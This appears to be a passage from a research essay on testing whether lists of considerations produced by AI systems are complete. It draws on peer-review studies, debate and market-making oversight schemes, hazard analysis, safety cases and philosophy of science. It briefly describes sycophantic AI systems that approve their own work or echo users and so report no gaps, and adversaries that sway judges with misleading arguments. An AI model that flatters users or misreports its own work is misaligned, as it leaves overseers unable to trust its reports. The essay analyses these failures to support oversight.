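The system raised 15 of the 20 points and the specialists raised 11, so the system meets the human-relative standard. The five that only the specialists raised disprove absolute completeness. The team can ask the system about each of those five. If it can explain four of them and apply them to the test, it left those four out even though it had the information to raise them. Six points were raised by both sides and nine by the system alone, which suggests that both sides missed at least seven or eight more (9 × 5 / 6 = 7.5), provided that a point found by one side is not less likely to be found by the other.

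Human specialists also miss points that their peers notice, so the system's five misses should be compared with those of a second panel of specialists. This panel would work separately, and we would count how many of the first panel's 11 points it leaves out. If it also misses five, the system's omissions are no worse than ordinary human ones.

The third step is necessary because an item that only one side raised may be wrong. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) measures how many of the issues that human reviewers raised about data-analysis projects were also found by AI reviewers. It notes that when the two disagree, the AI may have seen something the humans missed, or either side may have made a mistake. Matching the issues is also uncertain. In that study, 75 percent of the matches were clearly correct, 7.4 percent were incorrect, and the rest were in between.

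### Why the experts should write first

Experts who see the system's list first may *anchor* on it, meaning that their thinking stays close to what they have just read. They would then repeat more of the system's points and raise fewer of their own, making the list look more complete than it is.

*Timing Matters* (2025) provides some evidence that writers who use a language model from the start end up with ideas more like the model's than writers who first come up with their own. Those who started with the model scored 0.899 on the study's measure of similarity, against 0.648 for the others. They also wrote fewer supporting ideas, 3.9 on average against 5.6, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The study found no significant difference between the groups in how varied their ideas were.

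The form of the help also seems to matter. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's first ideas with the versions they refined with an AI system. The ideas became less diverse when the AI led the process or offered suggestions, but not when it asked questions. Neither study tested experts assessing research in their own field, who may anchor less. Still, having the experts write first adds almost no work.

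It can be useful to show experts the system's ideas after they have submitted their own lists. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that teams with AI help listed more possible impacts than teams without it, with equal or better quality. The teams with AI relied on their own conversation early on and used the AI more later, when it helped them expand on neglected topics. The chatbot company could add a similar second round, but it should count the new points separately because neither the experts nor the system produced them alone.

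### Anthropic's comparison with 28 researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that compared AI-generated research ideas with human experts' ideas. The researchers used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

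For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They could work for up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and tested them on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, averaged over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20 percent on average. But this compares the agents' best methods with typical human ones, and the best AI method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

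Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans couldn't. This put the humans at a serious disadvantage because the overall score is a geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero. For example, a method that closes 60, 50 and 0 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0, but closing 5 percent on the third would raise the score to about 25 percent. A researcher who saw the first result might have needed only a small correction to get the higher score.

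The agents' result on each problem is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans submitted about four ideas per problem. Chen and colleagues note that picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well the chosen method performs. They read the results as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

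The study doesn't count how many ideas were unique to either side. AI judges did search the literature and rate each idea's novelty from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas 36. On power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. But these scores measure distance from published work, so two lists could score the same whether they contained the same ideas or entirely different ones.

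Chen and colleagues also print the best human idea and the best AI method for reducing deception side by side. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The AI method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. The human idea concentrates the training on prompts where the model had given in to pressure. Each lacks the other's refinement, although another proposal from the same source, human or AI, may have included it.

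Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. This doesn't show that the researchers had nothing to add, because the agents had already read a large amount of human research in either case. The agents also quickly lost the variety that came from the human ideas. In one test, Chen and colleagues sorted methods into eight families. Teams that started from five different human ideas initially used a mix as varied as 3.7 equally common families, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one human idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams used the equivalent of about 1.3 families. A team can score well this way and still leave most of the alternatives unexplored.

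People had also chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, so the study couldn't reveal whether an important problem or benchmark was missing. One of its side experiments shows the danger of leaving out benchmarks. Agents working on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, were scored on only one benchmark. Their winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown or very rare problems may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents nothing to improve.

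### A type of idea that is missing everywhere

Comparing lists from one project can reveal individual omissions, but a team needs to compare lists from many projects to find a type of idea that a system regularly leaves out. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 121,640 recent papers from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They used a language model to extract each paper's central question, background and hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the question and background and asked for hypotheses.

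The researchers looked for *null hypotheses*, which claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship. In the blood pressure trial, one would be that the tablet does nothing and the apparent benefit comes from leaving out the patients who quit. The study's abstract says that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses, but the detailed results are less absolute. Human authors rarely proposed them, and every model did so even less often, including two systems that could search the web.

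A reader would struggle to notice a missing type of hypothesis in a single list. Suppose 3 percent of human hypotheses are null and a model never proposes any. Five human hypotheses would contain no null hypothesis 86 percent of the time, so five from the model would look normal. Among 10,000 hypotheses from each, the humans would have about 300 null hypotheses and the model none. In Bao and colleagues' survey, 6,749 scientists each received five AI hypotheses about their own paper, but they didn't detect the missing type. Software detected it by comparing the models' hypotheses with those in the scientists' papers.

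That software was 99.5 percent accurate when tested on examples written by a language model, half of which were null. Its errors matter more when null hypotheses are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 hypotheses were null, an error rate of 0.5 percent would mean wrongly labeling about 50 of the others as null. The questions may also have discouraged null hypotheses. One example asks why loans to groups have higher repayment rates than loans to individuals, which assumes that they do. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so the researchers weren't answering such a narrowly worded question. None of the models dates from 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

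Bao and colleagues think the models propose few null hypotheses because researchers publish few null results, so the training data contains little of this kind of reasoning. If they are right, this is a systematic omission. A team that knows about it can ask directly for reasons there might be no effect. But someone has to think of a category like null hypotheses before anyone can count how often it appears.

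### Paying a critic to find omissions

Expert time is expensive, so a team might have a second AI system look for what the first one left out. The best-known version of this is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right.

For the chatbot test, one system could claim that its list of eight considerations is complete. The developer would reward a second system, the critic, for naming an important omission that the judge accepted. The critic might point out that a separate filter could have produced all the refusals. The first system could try to rebut this, and the safety team could settle it by checking how it ran the test. Because the first system loses whenever the critic wins, it has an incentive to mention the filter first.

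The critic has replaced "something may be missing" with a claim about one item, which people can check. If it finds nothing, though, its silence is another report that nothing is missing. How much the silence is worth depends on how likely the critic was to speak up. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the list lacks an important consideration, and that the judge always rejects false objections:

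| Chance that the critic names an important omission if there is one | Chance that one remains after the critic finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 50% |

The team can estimate the left column with planted omissions, but the critic may be much worse at finding real ones. The better of Fox and colleagues' methods for checking doctors' notes caught about 37 percent of omissions. If the critic did only that well and found nothing, the chance of an omission would fall only from 50 to about 40 percent.

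A second critic helps if it notices different things from the first. If each has a 50 percent chance of finding an omission and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that an omission remains is 20 percent when neither finds one, down from 33 percent with only the first critic. If they always miss the same things, it stays at 33 percent.

Rewarding critics for every objection would encourage trivial ones, just as giving a model a point for each consideration could in training. Rewarding critics only for finding omissions that would change the conclusion reduces this problem, but then the judge has to recognise those omissions.

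Reinforcement learning can't reward a critic for a point it never raises during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier argument that debate training could help produce honest AI systems. That argument assumes, among other things, that the systems explore well enough during training, an assumption the paper doesn't test.

### Stopping when no argument changes the judge's mind

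Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making* builds on debate and gives the criticism a natural stopping point. One model, M, predicts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, writes arguments to move the judge's opinion as far as possible from M's prediction. M's prediction works like a market price, and the adversary like a trader who profits by showing that the price is wrong.

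Suppose the question is how likely the chatbot is to be safe, and M predicts that the judge will end up at 90 percent. The adversary could mention that all the requests were in English, which lowers the judge's estimate to 80. It would earn more by mentioning the filter, which lowers it to 20. If it does, M learns to predict 20 from the start. The process settles when nothing the adversary can add moves the judge away from M's prediction:

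largest |judge's opinion after hearing a − M's prediction| ≈ 0, over every argument a that the adversary can find

Unlike a fixed reward per omission, this rewards the adversary most for whatever would change the judge's mind the most, so nobody has to assign weights to the considerations in advance. But absolute completeness would require the same condition to hold for every argument, including those the adversary can't find. If the adversary never thinks of the filter, the process could settle at 80 percent.

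The result also depends on the judge. If she doesn't understand why the filter matters, she won't change her estimate, and the adversary earns nothing for raising the most important point. A misleading argument could also change her estimate, and the adversary would have a reason to use it unless a later argument would change it back. Her opinion can therefore be stable and still wrong. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a potentially robust and scalable alternative to debate. Even a market that worked as intended would miss anything its participants couldn't find or its judge couldn't understand.

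### What AI critics find and what they miss

Most experiments on debate measure whether it helps a judge choose the right answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps a judge check another model's answer. The critic can dispute the answer or agree with it, and when it agrees, the judge has the same problem as with a silent critic.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that answers they already knew wouldn't count as successes. Human judges improved, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A critic that names a real omission may therefore fail to convince an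 AI judge, and the debate may even make the judge less accurate.

Studies of peer review provide more direct evidence about omissions because they compare the problems that AI and human reviewers find in the same papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. Human reviewers had raised nothing similar to 26.0 percent of the AI reviewers' points. These points were generally correct and well supported, but tended to be less important than the AI points that humans had also raised.

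The share of human reviewers' points that AI reviewers also raised depends on what counts as the same point. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same target, such as a particular claim or experiment, for 83.0 percent of the human reviewers' points, but made the same specific criticism for only 46.3 percent. In the blood pressure trial, one critic might object that the team rounded the average too much, and another that the average leaves out the patients who quit. Both criticize the average, but only the second has found the fatal problem. A team that matched criticisms by target would greatly overestimate how much its AI critics had found.

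The AI reviewers also overlapped with one another much more than the human reviewers did, so adding a third AI reviewer probably helps less than adding a third human.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives some idea of what AI critics leave out. Human and AI reviewers commented on the same seven or so paragraphs per paper, only 23 percent of the paragraphs that either group commented on. The humans also raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system raised. These were about the paper as a whole, such as its scope, novelty and motivation. The AI reviewers wrote more comments overall and covered concrete technical problems more thoroughly.

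Human reviewers may care about novelty partly because journals ask them to, so not all of their concerns would change what readers should conclude from a paper. But a research idea can fail because it addresses the wrong question, and an AI critic that looks mainly for faults in individual paragraphs may miss this. For now, the evidence favours using AI critics alongside human experts.

### Experts miss things and change their minds

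If the specialists and the AI system leave out the same consideration, comparing their lists won't reveal it. Null hypotheses may be an example, because human researchers neglect them too. Bao and colleagues estimate that from 2010 to 2025, 74 percent of papers in medicine and 77 percent in social science reported no null finding in their abstracts. Specialists who learned from this literature would seldom expose a system's failure to ask whether an effect exists. Bao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which people tended to overlook solutions that involve removing something.

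The experts who judge the merged list may also favour ideas like their own. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated AI hypotheses on nine-point scales. For each 0.1 increase in a hypothesis's similarity to the scientist's own, on a measure where 1 means identical, they rated it about 0.34 points more probable and about 0.32 points less novel. Similar ideas may really be more likely to be true, since the scientists had good reasons for choosing their own. But an unfamiliar consideration could still be rated too low, even if nobody knows which side proposed it. Having experts from several backgrounds judge the list should reduce this bias.

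AI judges aren't yet a good workaround for this problem. Bao and colleagues asked three of them for ratings, and none correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure.

The same expert may also rate an idea differently a few weeks later. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate seven ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea was included both times without the researchers' knowledge. The reliability of its overall rating was 0.586, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards move in a particular direction.

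Inconsistency of this size can change which omissions a team counts as important. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error in a single rating at about 1.6 points. Suppose the team counts a consideration as important if it scores at least 7, and a judge would give one consideration a 6 on average. With that much error, a single rating would reach 7 about 26 percent of the time. The average of independent ratings from four such judges would reach 7 about 10 percent of the time.

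Drift can also make a system appear to improve. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to adjust an AI evaluator, which then chose the AI-generated ideas for the second round. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's scores. A team comparing this year's AI list with last year's should therefore have the same judges rate both lists in one sitting, or at least include some of last year's items unchanged.

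## When is there positive reason to think nothing important is missing?

The methods so far mostly expose omissions. A team that has tried them and found none still has to decide whether to rely on its list. It could argue that the list covers every case by definition, or that somebody searched for an omission and would probably have found one if there were one.

### Dividing a question into cases

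Mathematicians often prove a statement by splitting it into cases. One example is the claim that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. If n is even, the product has an even factor. If n is odd, n + 1 is even, so the product again has an even factor. Every whole number is even or odd, so nobody has to search for a third case.

Some research questions can also be divided into categories that cover every case. Every patient who started the blood pressure trial either finished it or quit. A team that has to write something under both headings must address the fifty patients who quit, even if nobody would otherwise have thought of them.

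But a division can also be complete without being informative. Suppose the team lists these explanations for the larger fall in the tablet group:

- The tablet lowered blood pressure.
- The groups differed by chance.
- Patients guessed which group they were in.
- Anything else.

These four branches cover every possible explanation because the last one is "anything else", and they would do so whatever the first three were. The patients who quit belong in that last branch, along with everything else the team hasn't considered. The team can therefore confirm that the branches cover every explanation without learning whether the true one is in the last branch.

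People also tend to underestimate that branch. Engineers use fault trees, which start from a failure and branch into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied trees for a car that won't start. One group of mechanics saw seven main branches, including "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw a tree with three branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to include failures from the missing branches, but *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also describe how the probability of the removed branches doesn't fully move to the "all other" branch. A team that receives a tidy tree from an AI system could make the same mistake.

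### Hazard analyses of the same equipment

Engineers have long dealt with this problem, because they have to list what could go wrong with a machine before it does. Their methods replace that open question with many smaller ones. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a *control structure*, a diagram of which people and components control which others. For each control action, such as "apply the brakes", they ask whether harm could follow if it doesn't happen, does happen, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

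*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that, without a systematic method, developers can't be highly certain that they have missed no significant risk. But such a method doesn't guarantee completeness. The four questions cover every control action in the diagram, but people decide what goes into the diagram. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that the diagram varies with the analysts' perspectives and significantly affects the results. In the chatbot test, a diagram might include the user, the chatbot and the grader but leave out the filter. The analysts could then answer every question the method generates without asking about the filter.

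*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a rare comparison that shows how much two professional analyses can differ. The UK Ministry of Defence had two contractors work on the same requirements for a piece of equipment, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent auditors matched the two lists halfway through this phase and again at the end. The second auditor didn't know the first one's results.

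| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On only one list | 34 | 11 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The capture-recapture estimate of the total implies that each contractor had found 49 to 67 percent of the hazards halfway through and 85 to 88 percent by the end. The final figures may be too high, because both teams followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, so they may have missed the same hazards. The figures could instead be too low, because the contractors had different designs and some hazards may have applied to only one of them.

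Some of the hazards that only one contractor listed were simple, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed, but for two of the rest, one chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs, such as the use of more toxic materials, explained most of the largest disagreements.

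Comparing an analysis with later accidents avoids relying on a second team. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP, a structured group review common in the chemical industry, identified 71 percent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Hazard reviews of matching industrial plants also differ. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared reviews of two industrial processes, each run at several sites. Hazards recognised at only one site were as common as hazards recognised at every site. Schmidt and Herbig are safety consultants reporting in a conference abstract, so this is fairly weak evidence, but it comes from working plants.

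### Doubts about completeness in safety cases

A safety case must turn such analyses into an argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for writing safety cases, requires a comprehensive search for *defeaters*, doubts that could undermine the argument. It also suggests building a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, partly to keep people from seeing only the evidence that supports their view.

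When writers split a claim into parts, the method lets them state explicitly, as a side-claim, that the parts cover everything. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives an example in which a reviewer suspects that the parts leave something out and attaches a doubt to the side-claim. Every claim that depends on the side-claim then counts as unsupported, including the main claim. The writers have to refute the doubt, change the assurance case or the system, or accept the problem as a small remaining risk.

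This prevents people from ignoring a doubt that somebody has raised. But the supporting software treats each step of the argument as sound until someone attaches a doubt, so a case that everyone overlooks has no effect. Bloomfield and colleagues leave how to search for doubts systematically to a separate document.

Even a doubt that someone has raised may be impossible to resolve. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They left open a doubt about one side-claim, that the company had identified all the remaining risks, because more evidence couldn't settle it.

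Such a doubt limits confidence in the whole argument, as the chance of an unlisted fault did in the chatbot test. High confidence is hard to reach even without it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small fragment of a safety case. The fragment had seven independent parts, all of which had to be true. A developer would need to be 99.3 percent confident in each part to be 95 percent confident in the fragment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

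### AI systems that analyse hazards

AI systems can now do some of this work, and software can stop them from skipping steps. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of failure. A language model has to fill each entry with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. But the same model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and nothing ensures that those are complete.

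Tetteh and colleagues used this tool with five models to analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Some of the extra entries could be trivial, but Claude's analyses also covered more than twice as many of the safety themes the researchers looked for. The researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds for every model except GPT-4o, and the counts usually changed very little. A team that used only one of the less thorough models could get similar results each time and not realise that another model would list many more unsafe actions. These are older models, so the gap may differ for current ones.

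*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Each model received a description of a driving situation in which the car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The model had to describe what could happen, who was at risk and how serious the risk was.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk, scoring above 0.93 out of 1 in 16 of the 18 set-ups. But the best score for describing the chain of events was only 0.20. Wu and colleagues read through examples of errors and found that the models often left out details such as bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one example, a model wrote that the car hits the vehicle ahead but didn't mention that this vehicle was 33 metres away, which affects whether the driver has time to react.

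The models could also keep a hazard in the analysis but exclude it from later safety work. With ordinary instructions, they wrongly classified 14.9 percent of the cases with a safety rating as needing no special safety measures. That share rose to 41.0 percent when Wu and colleagues prompted them to write out their reasoning first.

*SAFARI* can't show how often a model would overlook an entire hazard, because every task specified the malfunction. There is also little evidence about how well AI systems find defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls existing language-model methods promising but limited in coverage. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that earlier studies hadn't systematically evaluated the quality of AI-generated safety arguments. If a team asks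 an AI system for defeaters and gets none, the team therefore has little basis for judging how reassuring that result is.

### A search that finds nothing

The chances given earlier for a critic that finds nothing come from a formula that applies to any failed search. Let q be the probability, before the search, that an important omission exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it exists. The formula assumes that someone checks every reported omission and rejects the false ones.

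The search can find nothing in two ways. Either an omission exists and the search misses it, which has probability q(1 − d), or no omission exists, which has probability 1 − q. Together these give:

P(nothing found) = q(1 − d) + (1 − q) = 1 − qd

Dividing the probability of a missed omission by this total gives the probability that one remains:

P(omission remains, given nothing found) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

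If q and d are both 0.5, the probability that an omission remains is 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 percent. For n independent searches, the probability that they all miss an omission is (1 − d)^n, which replaces 1 − d in the calculation. With five such searches, this is 1 in 32, so the probability that an omission remains falls to about 3 percent. But if the five searches always succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 33 percent.

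The overlap between models suggests that real searches fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one in five important omissions is invisible to every search, and each search independently has a 62.5 percent chance of finding any of the others. Each search still finds half of all omissions on average:

| Searches that found nothing | Fully independent | One in five omissions invisible to all | Always succeed or fail together |
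|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 17% | 33% |

If the searches share a blind spot, running 20 instead of five adds almost nothing, because the first five would already have found nearly every omission that any of them could find.

The team also has to measure d on omissions like the ones it is worried about. Suppose again that a model finds 95 percent of planted flaws but only 21 percent of real ones. If q is 0.5 and a search finds nothing, the chance of an omission would be 5 percent using the first rate and 44 percent using the second. It would be 22 percent if a review found 71 percent of important omissions, as HAZOP did for the hazards in Suokas's accident reports.

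Very low estimates of the chance of an important omission are hard to justify. To reduce that chance from 50 to 1 percent, a single search would need to find 99 percent of important omissions. To be 95 percent confident that it does, a team would have to test it on 299 suitable omissions, and it would have to find all of them.

The starting value, q, also matters. If q is 0.9 instead of 0.5, five independent searches leave a 22 percent chance of an omission instead of 3 percent. The best evidence for q is probably a record of how often similar analyses later turned out to lack something important. Without such a record, the result depends heavily on how optimistic the team was at the start.

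### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have debated a closely related problem. Scientists often use *inference to the best explanation*, which means comparing the available explanations for some evidence and accepting the best one as true. In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. If all the explanations we have thought of are false, the best of them is false too.

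We therefore need an extra premise to conclude that the best explanation we have is probably true. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, state this premise: no explanation we have failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. In the blood pressure trial, "the tablet works" may be a better explanation than chance or guessing, but it is worse than one the team never considered, which is that the average leaves out the patients who quit.

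Their paper responds to Stathis Psillos, who defended such inferences by arguing that scientists don't choose among all imaginable explanations, because their background knowledge rules most of them out. This is a reasonable point in a mature field, but it helps only if the background knowledge is correct and doesn't exclude the true explanation. In johnswentworth's neurotransmitter example, the assumption that cells reabsorb most of the chemical would have been part of that background knowledge.

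In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén (2017) separates replies that revise the rule of inference from those that defend it as it stands. He discusses Peter Lipton's argument that scientists can always avoid the problem by comparing a theory with its negation, since one of the two must be true. But the negation of "the tablet caused the fall" is the "anything else" branch again, so to judge its probability, the team would have to estimate the probability of explanations it hasn't thought of.

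Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, instead revises the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. This usually happens fairly late in an inquiry. An explanation based on the patients who quit would be easily available to a trial specialist, but one based on an undiscovered interaction with food wouldn't. So meeting Davey's condition would support something closer to human-relative completeness than to absolute completeness.

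Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, rejects the assumption that an explanation is supported by being better than its rivals. If he is right, a team without a full list of alternatives could still have good reason to believe that the tablet works. That would make a complete list less necessary, but it wouldn't be evidence that the team's list is complete.

### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

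Van Fraassen's objection shows that the true explanation could be missing, but not how often it is. Kyle Stanford looked to the history of science for an answer in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He starts from *eliminative inference*, in which scientists support a theory by ruling out its competitors. This is reliable only if they have considered all the serious competitors. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about equally well and that later scientists came to accept. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

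*Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) points out that Stanford draws this conclusion from all fields and periods of science. If his argument works, it is a reason to start with a high q. But his evidence concerns alternatives to major theories, so it is a weaker guide to how often a competent team misses a familiar kind of problem, such as patients quitting a trial.

Critics have also questioned whether the failures of individual scientists show that science as a whole fails. One physicist may miss an alternative that her colleagues think of. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) examines this objection and possible answers. The objection is strongest when many people with different training have worked on a question for a long time, which is rarely true of a single safety assessment.

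In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) defends scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, and considers Stanford's historical argument a red herring. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, argues instead that it reveals something important about why science sometimes falls short. The dispute matters less for completeness than for realism, because scientists may have left out something important even if everything in their theory is approximately true.

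Stanford doesn't treat all of science alike. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* describes his scepticism as piecemeal, but argues that he has trouble keeping it that way. A piecemeal approach suits a team that needs a value for q, because the team can use the record of similar safety assessments instead of the history of physics.

### The no-alternatives argument

Stanford used past failures to argue that alternatives probably exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger examined the opposite inference in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They asked when a failure to find alternatives to a theory makes that theory more likely to be right. Their model uses four variables:

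- H: the theory is adequate.
- Y: the number of adequate alternatives.
- D: how difficult the problem is for the scientists working on it.
- F: the scientists have searched for an alternative and found none.

In simplified form, the proof relies on five assumptions:

1. Once we know Y, learning F doesn't change the probability of H.
2. Y and D are independent.
3. More alternatives never make F more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
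4. More alternatives never make H more likely.
5. For at least some possible numbers of alternatives, having more of them makes both F and H less likely.

Under these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives is evidence that few exist, and having few alternatives makes the theory more probable. Therefore, P(H | F) is greater than P(H).

To illustrate the steps with invented numbers, suppose a theory has either no adequate alternatives or three, with equal probability. The theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate if there are none and a 25 percent chance if there are three. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If three alternatives exist, a search has a 20 percent chance of finding none of them on an easy problem and a 90 percent chance on a hard one.

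| | Before the search | After it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate alternative exists | 50% | 65% |
| The problem is hard | 50% | 61% |
| The theory is adequate | 58% | 67% |

The failed search makes the theory more probable, but it also makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which is the rival explanation for finding nothing. The theory's probability would rise to 79 percent if the scientists already knew that the problem was easy, but only to 59 percent if they knew it was hard.

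The proof guarantees an increase, but the increase may be small. Tushar Menon, in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), argued that it is significant only if people choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities needed are plausible in a successful research field. This reply is less useful for conceptual research, where people seldom find out which of their past conclusions were right and so can't easily show that a field has been successful.

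Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without new empirical evidence. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, questions the second assumption, since a more complex problem may well have a different number of alternatives, and proves a more general version of the theorem.

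### When one system both proposes and searches

A team might ask an AI system for a list of considerations and then ask the same system what the list lacks. If it replies that nothing is missing, the hardest assumption to meet is the fifth, that the search is more likely to find nothing when nothing is missing than when something is. If the system's search never covers patients who quit, it will give the same reply whether or not fifty of them did, so the reply is no evidence about that problem.

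Even without a complete blind spot, the first request makes the second one less informative. Suppose a system raises half of all important considerations 90 percent of the time and the other half only 10 percent of the time. On average, it raises 50 percent of them. But it will usually have put the easy ones on its list already, so about 90 percent of the omissions are hard ones. Its chance of finding an omission in the second round is therefore:

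d = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the first round left out something important. If the same system searches again and finds nothing important to add, that chance falls only to 45 percent. If a different searcher finds nothing, it falls to 33 percent, assuming that this searcher also finds half of the important ideas on average and that its strengths are unrelated to the system's.

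The first assumption also becomes doubtful, because a system that tends to approve of its own work, or of whatever its user seems to believe, may report no gaps whether or not any exist. The team cannot easily rely on many copies of one model to catch what one copy misses, as a scientific community might do for one person, because the copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

Exhaustive division has a similar weakness when one system both draws the control structure and fills in the entries. If the system leaves the filter out of the diagram, none of the entries will cover it. The team can reduce this risk by having engineers draw the diagram from the chatbot's code and settings, which would show the filter even if no one had thought of it as a problem.

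For the failed search, the team should measure d on omissions the system has actually made. It could collect earlier lists that experts later found were missing something important, give the system each list without the experts' additions, and count how often the system finds what was missing. Averaging over all important considerations instead would overstate the reliability of the system's second look.
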